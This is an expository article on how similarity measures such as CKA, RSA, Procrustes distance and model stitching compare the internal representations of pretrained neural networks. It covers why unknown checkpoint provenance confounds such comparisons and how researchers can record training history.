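# Comparing the internal representations of pretrained models when their training history is unknown or uncontrolled

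## What a similarity score compares and what it leaves out

Comparing the representations of two trained neural networks means measuring the similarity of their internal activations rather than their outputs. A network passes each input, such as an image or a sentence, through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations. A researcher feeds both networks the same inputs, records the activations at one layer of each, and computes a single similarity score from the two records. Several of the methods come from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain regions with one another and with computer models. In machine learning, the networks are often pretrained, meaning that someone else trained them and put them online. A researcher downloads a checkpoint, which is a single saved set of weights. Identifying it requires the file and its revision,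 not just the name, because a publisher can replace the file behind a name.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 photographs from the scene collection Places-365 through 78 vision models and scored how closely the models matched in which photographs they represented close together. Models that did well on a broad set of other visual tasks matched one another more closely than weak models did. From this and a similar comparison between vision models and language models, Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks in general are converging on a shared representation of reality.

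### From activations to one number

For n inputs and a layer of p units, the representation is a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Row i holds the activations for input i, and column j holds the activations of unit j across inputs. For example, 1,000 photographs and a layer of 768 units give a 1,000 × 768 matrix, while a second model with a wider layer might give a 1,000 × 2,048 matrix. Some layers produce a grid of numbers for an image, or one vector for each word fragment of a sentence, which the researcher must first flatten or average into a single row.

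Each row belongs to the same photograph in both matrices, but the columns don't correspond. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the two systems share no coordinate system, so there is nothing to correlate directly. This would be true even if the layers had the same width, because anyone can shuffle the units of a layer, shuffle the next layer's weights to match, and get a network with exactly the same outputs. More generally, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

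Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method, gives a similarity score that is unaffected by every invertible linear transformation. This invariance is too strong. Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any score with this property gives the same value for every representation of full rank. A layer of 2,048 units tested on 1,000 photographs already meets that condition. The property also discards the relative size of different directions in activation space. Those sizes carry information, since networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

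*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a method from neuroscience for comparing two systems without matching their units. The method measures the distance between each system's representations of every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables of distances. For n inputs, both tables are n × n, whatever the width of the layers.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, follows the same plan with inner products in place of distances. Subtract from every column of X and Y its mean. Linear CKA is then

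CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the entry in the table XXᵀ times the matching entry in YYᵀ. The denominator divides out the size of the two tables. What remains is the cosine of the angle between them, if one reads each table as a single long vector. It reaches 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no unit in one layer correlates with any unit in the other. With only one unit in each layer it would be the familiar squared correlation.

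Rotating the axes of either representation or multiplying all its activations by one constant leaves linear CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. The score weights each direction by the variance along it, so two models that agree on a few dominant directions can score high and still differ in many of the lower-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions in a late layer of 64 units. Linear CKA is trusted largely because of a test in the same paper. Using ten networks of one architecture trained from different random starts, they measured how often the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. It was 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent with the variants of canonical correlation.

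Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the original version, from neuroscience. It takes the table of distances for each model, keeps each pair of inputs once (499,500 pairs for 1,000 photographs) and correlates the two lists. The analyst chooses both the distance and the kind of correlation. The usual rank correlation uses only the order of the distances, so stretching them without changing their order has no effect. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), notes that rotation does not affect Euclidean distance but can change the correlation distance popular in brain research.

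Procrustes distance keeps the coordinates and looks for the best alignment:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖_F

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. Zero means a perfect match, and larger values mean less similarity. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes it as the ordinary distance left over once rotations and reflections are gone. Overall scale stays in: double every activation of one model and the distance changes. A version based on angles removes scale too. In this form the two layers need equal width, so the researcher may have to project one of them down, which is one more choice. The attraction is that, under conditions which *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) sets out, the result is a true metric, and a researcher who wants to sort many models into clusters needs one.

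Neighbour overlap, the measure Huh and colleagues used, is the easiest to picture. For each photograph, list its k nearest neighbours in model A and its k nearest in model B, count the names on both lists, and average:

overlap = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ | N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i) |

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means every input has the same k neighbours in both models, and 0 means no neighbours coincide. Two unrelated representations would still overlap by chance at a rate of k/(n − 1), about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs. The score does not depend on the order of the neighbours within the list, their distances, or anything about the 989 photographs outside it. Huh and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer the score to CKA, which had shown them only a very weak trend. They argued that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical.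 The choice matters because a distortion that preserves the order of all distances leaves every list of neighbours intact but can still lower CKA, as Shi, Han and colleagues observe in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026).

### Provenance and confounding

Each of the four formulas takes only two matrices as input. None includes the training data, the loss or the random initialization, although all of these helped produce the numbers in the matrices. A checkpoint's provenance is everything that produced it.

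A case with unusually good records shows the parts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, retrained Google's language model BERT 25 times.

- **Data:** a collection of books plus English Wikipedia.
- **Objective**, the loss that training reduces: chiefly predicting words hidden from the model.
- **Recipe**, the remaining choices in training: the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 256 sequences, two million steps.
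- **Seed**, the number that fixes a run's random choices: here the initial weights and the order of the training examples, the only things that differed among the 25 runs.
- **Ancestry**, any earlier trained model the checkpoint was built from: none, since every run started from scratch.
- **Later fine-tuning:** further training on a narrower task, which the team did separately for each benchmark.

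Even this team could not reproduce the original BERT exactly, whether they trained for one or two million steps. The original dataset was no longer available, so they used a newer one that other researchers had collected by the same method. On one benchmark the original BERT beat all 25 of their models, and on another it did worse than all of them.

Most checkpoints come with little documentation of their training. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that people fine-tune open models, quantize them (store the weights at lower precision), prune them (delete some weights) and merge them with others, often without documenting it. One model producer quoted in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) said that "modern models are rarely built from scratch". *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in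 July 2026, and cites a measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models there have no documented parent. An undocumented fine-tuning step can shift a similarity score. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, were less similar to those of language models after CLIP was fine-tuned on image classification.

Full documentation would not settle the matter either, because the known differences between models tend to occur together. The 78 vision models fall into a few groups, and the table includes one model from each of three groups.

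| Checkpoint | Architecture | Objective | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vision transformer | Classification with labels | ImageNet-21k |
| B | ResNet-50 | Contrastive learning | Places-365 |
| C | ResNet-18 | Alignment-and-uniformity loss | Synthetic images |

ResNets are convolutional networks, a different design from transformers. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels to give similar vectors to two versions of one image and different vectors to different images. The alignment-and-uniformity loss is a variant of this idea. Suppose B and C are more similar to each other than either is to A. The reason could be that both are convolutional, or that both learned without labels from related losses. The three scores fit either explanation equally well. This is confounding, which means that two or more possible causes vary together, so we can't tell which one produced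 the difference. Adding checkpoints helps only if they break this pattern, as a ResNet-50 trained with labels would, because it shares its architecture with B and its kind of objective with A.

Researchers in several fields have had trouble telling which difference between models explains a result, because the models differ in more than one way. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, attribute the uncertainty about why vision models resemble the brain partly to earlier studies' use of pretrained networks that differed in objective, architecture and data at once. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* describes the problem as prevalent in work that predicts neural responses from trained networks, and avoids it by using networks that differ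 only in task. In research on models for satellite and other geographic data, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counts 94 papers that each used a unique combination of training datasets, so it is often impossible to tell whether a gain came from a new architecture or new data.

Two checkpoints can differ in more ways than they appear to. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of driving models, looked for two public checkpoints that differed only in whether their training data came from simulation or real roads. Two UniDriveVLA checkpoints seemed to qualify because they had the same preprocessing, planning objective and model class, but comparing their parameter names and shapes showed that they had different architectures.

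### Three claims that one score may serve

How much any of this matters depends on the claim. Take a linear CKA of 0.6 between checkpoints A and B (an invented figure).

A similarity score may serve as a description of how two model files compare at specific layers on specific inputs. For example, two files might have a linear CKA of 0.6 at the chosen layers on a set of 1,000 photographs. Anyone with the files and the photographs can recompute that score, and it would stay the same if one model's publisher later revealed undisclosed training data. The description is therefore valid even when the training history is unknown, provided the researcher records exactly which files, layers and inputs were used.

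A researcher may use a similarity score to attribute a difference between models to a cause, for example by claiming that the score is only 0.6 *because* A is a transformer and B is not. This claim predicts that a convolutional version of A, which may not exist, would resemble B more if everything else stayed the same. Supporting it requires a pair of models known to differ only in architecture. Raugel and colleagues built such pairs for a different factor, the type of image. They trained three copies of one vision transformer with the same configuration on 10 million images each, using everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. Their wider family of models also includes a large model trained on 1.7 billion everyday photographs. Comparing it with the model trained on 10 million would not isolate the effect of the amount of data,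 because their batch sizes also differ (4,096 and 2,048). Readers can spot this only because the paper lists the batch sizes. When a checkpoint's training history is unknown, they cannot check for such differences, so an attribution depends on the assumption that no other relevant factor differs.

A similarity score may also be used to support a general claim, such as that transformers and convolutional networks represent scenes differently. That claim covers models that nobody has compared, including some that nobody has trained. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, the particular model someone tested, from the procedure that made it, and warn that results about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. Shi and colleagues formalize this distinction mathematically. They describe a procedure by its data distribution, training sample size, model class, objective and training method,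 and ask how probable it is that two models, drawn independently from two such procedures, will meet a given standard of similarity. One pair of checkpoints provides only one sample for estimating that probability, and changing the random seed alone can change the result. If the checkpoints' provenance is unknown, nobody can say which procedures they came from, and if they share an ancestor, they were not drawn independently.

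Huh and colleagues make a general claim about convergence, and a varied set of models is useful for testing it. If networks that differ in architecture, objective and data still have similar representations, a shared architecture, objective or dataset can't be the reason. This reasoning holds only where the models actually differ, and their training sets may overlap in ways no one has recorded, such as by including the same web pages. The 78 models also have some known overlap, because they include both CLIP models and models fine-tuned from CLIP, so they provide fewer than 78 independent pieces of evidence.

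Training the models oneself would control their history, but it takes a lot of compute. Each MultiBERTs run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, and BERT is much smaller than current language models. Sellam and colleagues note that most published results therefore rest on a small number of released checkpoints. A better reason to study those checkpoints is that they are the models people build on, and a replica trained under controlled conditions is a different model from the one in use.

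## Why models that perform equally well can differ inside

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still get a low similarity score when their hidden layers are compared. The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, and many different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. Details such as the initial weights and the weight decay determine which of them a training run reaches, and the publisher of a checkpoint may never have recorded those details.

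### One function, many hidden layers

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinearity. It turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the output as it was:

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden representation, however, is now GW₁x. No test of the network's behaviour, on any data, can reveal which version one has.

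If G is a rotation, linear CKA between the two versions stays at 1, but a stretch can lower it a long way. Suppose the hidden layer has d uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. Let G multiply one of them by a, and let the readout W₂ divide it by a again. The matrix products in the formula for linear CKA are then covariance matrices, up to a factor that cancels. The original layer's covariance matrix is the identity, with norm √d. The stretched layer's matrix has a² in one diagonal place and 1 in the other d − 1, so its norm is √(a⁴ + d − 1). The covariance between the layers has a in one place and 1 in the others, so its squared norm is a² + d − 1. This gives

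CKA = (a² + d − 1) / (√d · √(a⁴ + d − 1))

With 100 features, doubling one of them (a = 2) only lowers the score to 0.96. The score falls to 0.46 at a = 5 and about 0.20 at a = 10, although every output is identical. It falls because the stretched feature's share of the total variance rises, from 1 per cent before stretching to about half at a = 10.

Moving points has a similar effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a copy of a representation in which a fraction ρ of the points stay put and all the others move a distance c in one direction. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the move has no effect on anything downstream. They proved that as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

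ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / q) · √D

where m is the mean of the points that stayed, q is the average squared length of all the points, and D (the participation ratio) estimates how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. One outlier is enough to bring the score down. CKA centres the data, so moving 999 points one way amounts to moving the last one the other way. If that point has average length and D is 25, the limit is 0.005.

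Davari and colleagues also built an optimization procedure that raised or lowered CKA between networks with little change in their behaviour. This shows that such changes are possible, but not how often they happen in ordinary training. However, Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the very high CKA between late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points, so CKA's sensitivity also matters for networks that have not been manipulated.

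Nonlinear networks have less freedom than linear ones to change internally while computing the same function, but their features can still be rescaled. With the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. So does duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units with no outgoing weights. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Using only changes that leave the function exactly the same, they produced a table of similarities between inputs that no longer followed the digit classes. When they required only that the predicted labels on the training set stay the same, they could arrange the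 hidden activations into a picture of two elephants.

### What selects one hidden layer

Trained networks don't end up with arbitrary internal representations, so something narrows the choice of solution. Braun and colleagues worked out the complete set of optimal solutions for two-layer linear networks. Most of these solutions leave the table of inner products almost unconstrained. If the sum of the squared weights must also be as small as possible, the data determine the hidden layer up to a rotation, so every such solution has the same table. Weight decay, a common part of training recipes that penalises large weights, pushes networks towards these solutions. Minimising the size of the hidden activations and readout weights also fixes the table, but generally at different values. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different tables if one minimises the first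 quantity and the other minimises the second.

Performance on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it cannot distinguish between solutions that split this product differently across the two layers. The same holds for robustness to noise in the inputs. With noise in the weights, however, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the readout weights, so the solutions that tolerate this noise best have a fixed geometry. Braun and colleagues tested this on digit-recognition networks trained from eight random starts. Versions with rescaled, duplicated or useless units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise partly averages out.

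That analysis covers which solutions exist, and leaves open which one a training run reaches. Shi and colleagues answered this for a linear autoencoder, a network whose encoder E compresses an input and whose decoder W reconstructs it. All its best solutions on one training set differ only by an invertible matrix like G. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the quantity EEᵀ − WᵀW stays at its starting value throughout training. It measures how unbalanced the encoder and decoder were when their weights were still random. At a best solution, a direction whose squared length the encoder stretches by ω is one that the decoder shrinks by the same factor. If the initial imbalance along that direction was λ, then ω − 1/ω = λ, and so

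ω = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

An imbalance of 0 gives no stretch, and an imbalance of 3 multiplies squared lengths by 3.3. The random initial weights therefore still affect the geometry after training. Shi and colleagues proved that two runs from independent random starts have a CKA below 1 with probability one, and that more training data does not bring it to 1. CKA does approach 1 as the data grow if training uses weight decay or ties the decoder to the encoder (W = Eᵀ). Small initial weights produce almost no stretch. Momentum and finite step sizes break the conservation law, so the optimizer also affects the geometry.

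In experiments with this autoencoder, none of the 48 pairs of runs trained with plain gradient descent at each training-set size came within the chosen tolerance on CKA, distances or neighbour lists. With weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights, the runs agreed reliably once there were 4,096 training examples.

Shi and colleagues then trained image networks on CIFAR-5m, a large collection of CIFAR-like pictures, and recorded their predictions in advance. Weight decay worked as they expected: at 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbour lists. Momentum also mattered, since the imbalance it created added about five times as much to the disagreement in distances as the imbalance that gradient flow preserved. Other predictions failed:

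- **Neighbour lists without weight decay.** They had predicted unreliable agreement, but all 96 pairs agreed at 250,000 images.
- **Small initial weights with momentum.** These should have made agreement reliable at 250,000 images and did not.
- **Balanced or small initial weights under gradient flow.** These should have produced reliable agreement on distances at both training-set sizes. They did so in only one of the four combinations of initialization and size.

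The linear theory therefore predicts the effects of weight decay well but those of initialization poorly, and it overstates the damage to neighbour lists.

### Two objectives, one ordering of distances

The second theorem of Shi and colleagues concerns the objective. They analysed two contrastive losses, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in an idealised model with a finite set of inputs. Both learners see the same information, namely how often two inputs turn up as a matching pair. As the data grow, the InfoNCE learner places two inputs at some squared distance D, and the spectral learner places them at

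2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. This function always increases, so the two learners agree on which pairs are closer than which others. It also flattens out, so they disagree about how much closer. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Neighbour overlap between the learners goes to 1, while CKA settles below 1 and stays there however much data they get. Lowering the temperature of the InfoNCE learner only rescales its distances, which CKA ignores.

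Simulations of this model matched the theorem, but only with very large amounts of data. At about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs had exactly the same ordering of all distances among eight inputs, while 94 did at about 17 billion.

The theorem's prediction failed in trained networks. At 500,000 CIFAR-5m images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on neighbour lists. Shi and colleagues also fitted the best increasing function from one network's distances to the other's. If the theorem applied, this function would have removed all the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, but it removed a median of 15 per cent. For pretrained vision and language models, such a function explained almost nothing beyond the straight-line fit. When two checkpoints with different objectives have a low CKA, it is therefore not safe to assume that they share an ordering of distances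 and differ only in scale.

### Differences that no matrix can undo

When two models of a common type give identical outputs, their last-layer representations can differ by any invertible linear transformation, but in no other way. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models of this type, in which the probability of a label y for an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Image classifiers and language models that predict the next word fragment have this form. The result holds if the two models give exactly equal probabilities for all inputs and labels, and their vectors span the whole space. There is no comparable result yet for earlier layers.

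Separately trained models never match exactly, and the guarantee does not hold for models that only nearly match. Nielsen and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They built two models whose representations form one cluster per label, arranged differently in each model. Then they lengthened the label vectors without changing the representations. Longer label vectors make both models more confident, so the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero. Only those probabilities depended on which labels were neighbours. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. Canonical correlation is unaffected by invertible linear maps, so no choice of G could map one model's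 representations onto the other's.

Ordinary training can also produce networks that perform equally well but differ inside. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 twice on CIFAR-10 with a final representation of only two dimensions. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The networks' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of 1.13 between them. Some of the difference in arrangement may come from using only two dimensions, which forces clusters into positions that a wider layer could avoid. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

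*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that if two models have similar logits, the raw scores from which they compute probabilities, then their representations must be close to linearly related. Similar probabilities are a weaker condition and do not guarantee this. The distinction matters for distilled models, which learn to imitate the output of a larger "teacher" model. A student that closely matches the teacher's probabilities may still lose concepts that a linear readout could recover from the teacher.

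### Easy features take up most of the variance

Gradient-based training consistently favours some of the possible hidden layers over others, and this bias can make a similarity score too high or too low. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, and a single linear readout could recover each feature from the last hidden layer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind in which the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of that layer's variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

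The easy feature accounts for more of the variance than the hard one partly because networks learn it first, and its share keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap arises because there are many ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute exclusive or ("one or the other but not both") from simpler steps in several ways, and the resulting hidden layers are not related by any linear map. Different training runs can produce networks that use different methods.

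Under representational similarity analysis, a model trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some models trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to models trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. A high similarity score may therefore reflect simple features that almost any training would produce, and two models may score low even though they share an ability.

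Lampinen and colleagues found that these biases generally persisted under different optimizers and kinds of regularization, including weight decay. The biases also appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them. Because the order of training affects representations, an unrecorded stage in a checkpoint's history can change them even when the model's behaviour on the tests stays much the same. The study used small, artificial tasks, chosen so that the correct computation was known, and the effect may differ in size in large pretrained models.

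### The case from model stitching

There is also good evidence that separately trained networks have a great deal in common. It comes from model stitching, which replaces the similarity score with a practical test: can the second half of one network work with the first half of another? The researcher takes the layers of network B up to layer ℓ, feeds their output through a small trainable connecting layer s, and passes the result to the layers of network A after ℓ. Both networks stay frozen, and only s learns. The stitching penalty is

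min over s of L(A_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B_≤ℓ) − L(A)

where L is the error on A's task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that the stitching penalty, the increase in error after stitching, was small in most of their comparisons. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, stitching at any layer raised error by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching networks trained on ImageNet without labels to one trained with labels raised it by at most about 5 points. The first layers of a network trained on 25,000 images even improved a network trained on 10,000. Untrained networks gave high penalties, especially at later layers, so the connecting layer alone can't explain the low penalties for trained networks. In one comparison of a self-supervised and a supervised ResNet-18, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending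 on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

The two methods disagree because they are insensitive to different changes. A linear connecting layer can undo G, so the stretched network from the worked example, with its CKA of 0.20, would have a penalty of zero. The layer can also discard whatever the receiving network doesn't need. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but the connecting layer drops them. Stitching is stricter in one respect. Shuffling the positions in an image layer leaves CKA unchanged, but the connecting layer Bansal and colleagues used for convolutional networks treats every position alike, so it can't put them back in order. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, the quantity behind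 CKA. However, perfect stitching doesn't guarantee a high CKA, as the worked example shows.

This tolerance can also make different networks look alike. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise digits by shape and another to recognise plain patches of colour. When they joined the two using images in which each digit always had its own background colour, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. They then fed only colour patches through the colour network into networks trained on grey digits, and accuracy rose from 99 to 100 per cent. Ten clusters of random noise also worked. Apparently, the connecting layer only has to map ten clusters to the ten regions that the receiving network uses for its ten classes. The grey-digit and noise tests departed from the method of Bansal and colleagues by training the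 connecting layer on a task the receiving network had never learned, but the first test did not. A small loss of accuracy after joining two networks is therefore evidence that one can use the other's representation, but only weak evidence that both extract the same information from the input.

How the connecting layer is trained also affects the result. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares training it on the task with fitting it directly to the receiving network's activations. Training on the task can make a network layer appear more similar to another layer than to itself, and direct fitting avoids this fault.

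With large pretrained models, a high penalty can be equally misleading. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined DINOv2, trained on images alone, to SigLIP2, trained on images with text. When they stitched the models at layer 2 of 24 and trained the connecting layer on the task, accuracy on an image-classification benchmark was 25.1 per cent, compared with 46.7 and 53.5 per cent for simple linear classifiers on the two original models. When they first trained the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving model's final features, the same stitch reached 51.7 per cent. The low figure came from a badly trained connecting layer, not from incompatible models. At later layers, the stitched model did better than either original. It also did better than each original with the same connecting layer inserted, so the extra trainable layer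 does not fully explain the gain.

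## Finding out what each checkpoint is and how it was trained

A researcher can learn little about a model's weight decay, starting weights or order of training from its behaviour, and has to look for these in the model's files and documentation. The researcher can record them in a provenance record, a short form for each checkpoint. It is best to complete the form before computing any scores, so that the scores can't influence the entries.

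### The fields of the record

| Field | What to write down | What a blank costs |
|---|---|---|
| File and revision | Repository, revision code, checksum of the weights file | Nobody can recompute the score, because nobody knows which weights produced it |
| Architecture variant | Depth, width and any departure from the published design | A difference in design can pass for an effect of training |
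| Data | Datasets, versions, amounts, filtering | Two models may be similar because they saw the same examples, and nobody can rule this out |
| Objective | The loss at each stage of training | Models with different objectives may end up in one group |
| Recipe | Optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, length, augmentation | Any difference between two models might come from these settings |
| Seed | The seed, and whether runs with other seeds exist | Nobody can tell whether two models began from the same random weights |
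| Parent model | The checkpoint that supplied the starting weights, or "none" | Two relatives may pass for independent models |
| Later changes | Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning, merging | A score may reflect a late change and not the original training |
| Input processing | Image size, cropping and scaling, or the rules for splitting text | A low score may come from feeding a model inputs in the wrong format |

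A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so two files with different checksums are different files whatever their names.

Each entry also needs a note of how the researcher knows it. An entry is *documented* if the publisher states it, *inferred* if the researcher worked it out from other evidence, and *unknown* if neither applies. If a model was trained from scratch, the record should say that it has no parent, because an empty field could also mean that the parent is unknown.

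Recording each model's training objective separately helps catch models that have been put in the wrong group, which is a common mistake. Khaous and Wisniewski tested how well 27 representations of speech capture the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Late in the work, they noticed that two models in the group they called self-supervised had learned from transcriptions. They had already registered the group for their final analyses, so they left it unchanged and reported how much that choice affected the results.

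### One name, several sets of weights

The name ResNet-50 does not identify a single model. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of weights under that name. According to PyTorch's *resnet50*, one reaches 76.13 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and the other 80.86 per cent. Both have 25,557,032 parameters and come in files of 97.8 MB, so parameter count and file size cannot distinguish them. The first set comes from a simple training recipe and closely reproduces the results of the original ResNet paper, while the second comes from a newer recipe.

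Which set of weights a program loads depends on the setting it uses. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* explains that DEFAULT currently loads the second set but may load a different one in a later version of the library. The older command, `pretrained=True`, loads the first. Switching an old script to DEFAULT therefore changes the model. If a paper reports only "ResNet-50 from torchvision", readers can't tell which set it used. Other names in the library are just as ambiguous. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, for example, has three sets of weights, with accuracies of 81.1, 81.9 and 85.3 per cent.

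The two sets of ResNet-50 weights also require different preprocessing. The program resizes each image to 256 pixels for the first set and 232 for the second, then keeps the central 224. The second network therefore receives more of each photograph, since the crop covers about 97 per cent of the resized side, compared with 88 per cent for the first. PyTorch bundles the right steps with each set of weights. According to its documentation, the wrong preprocessing can lower accuracy or give incorrect outputs, and some layers, such as batch normalization, behave differently during training and during use. The researcher must therefore switch the model to evaluation mode before recording activations.

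Two checkpoints labeled ResNet-50 can have different architectures. ResNet-50 shrinks its grid of activations by moving a filter two steps at a time. This happens in the first convolution of a block (1×1) in the original paper, but in the 3×3 convolution that follows in torchvision's variant, called ResNet V1.5. The step size is not a weight, so both designs have weights of the same shapes. Comparing parameter names and shapes, which exposed the mismatched driving models in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, would miss this difference.

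On a model hub such as Hugging Face, the contents behind a name can also change. Each version of a repository has its own revision code, but a program that loads a model by name alone gets whichever version is current or already on the machine. For their speech study, Khaous and Wisniewski took eleven checkpoints from a public hub, and their machine had stored two revisions each for six of them. Nothing saved with the results showed which revision had produced them. Their paper gives a revision code for each of the six and marks it as doubtful. It marks nine untrained control networks the same way because their layer sizes came from three of these checkpoints.

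Khaous and Wisniewski judged that the missing information did not invalidate their findings but weakened their claim that anyone could reproduce them. They could easily have saved the revision codes at the time, but could not recover them afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by requesting each model by revision code and storing that code and a checksum in the same file as the activations. File names are not enough to identify what a file contains. In a separate part of the project, the team had two files with the same name and path on two machines, one from a partial run and one from a complete run.

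### How much publishers document

The remaining fields depend largely on what the publisher chose to write down. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. In these machine-readable fields, which publishers fill in, only 29.6 per cent of the models named a base model (their parent) and 7.1 per cent named a training dataset.

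These figures are only a rough measure of how much is unknown. Some publishers leave the field empty but describe their data in ordinary text or in a paper, and a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. A completed field may also be of little use. Among the better-known models and their ancestors, Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names but could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site.

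Most models on the site are also obscure (92 per cent had no "likes"), and few researchers would choose to compare them. A sample of models that people download gives higher numbers. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a program to compile the contents of each model's repository into a standard inventory, then counted how often each field had an entry.

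| Information | Share of the 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Training or related datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (numerical settings of the model or its training) | 25.4% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The program probably caused some of the gaps. It returned nothing under "information about training" or "intended use" for any of the models, which suggests that it does not collect those fields properly. The low figure for descriptions may have a similar cause. The figures are therefore a better guide to what a program can find than to what a patient reader could. When choosing models, it is useful to know that 65 per cent of those with a link to a paper also listed datasets, compared with 35 per cent of those without.

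Tracing a model's ancestors is harder than finding its immediate parent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* reports a survey from April and May 2026 of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Among publishers, 54 per cent said the information was scattered across several sites, and 40 per cent said the makers had not documented the base model. Among users, the figures were 42 and 45 per cent.

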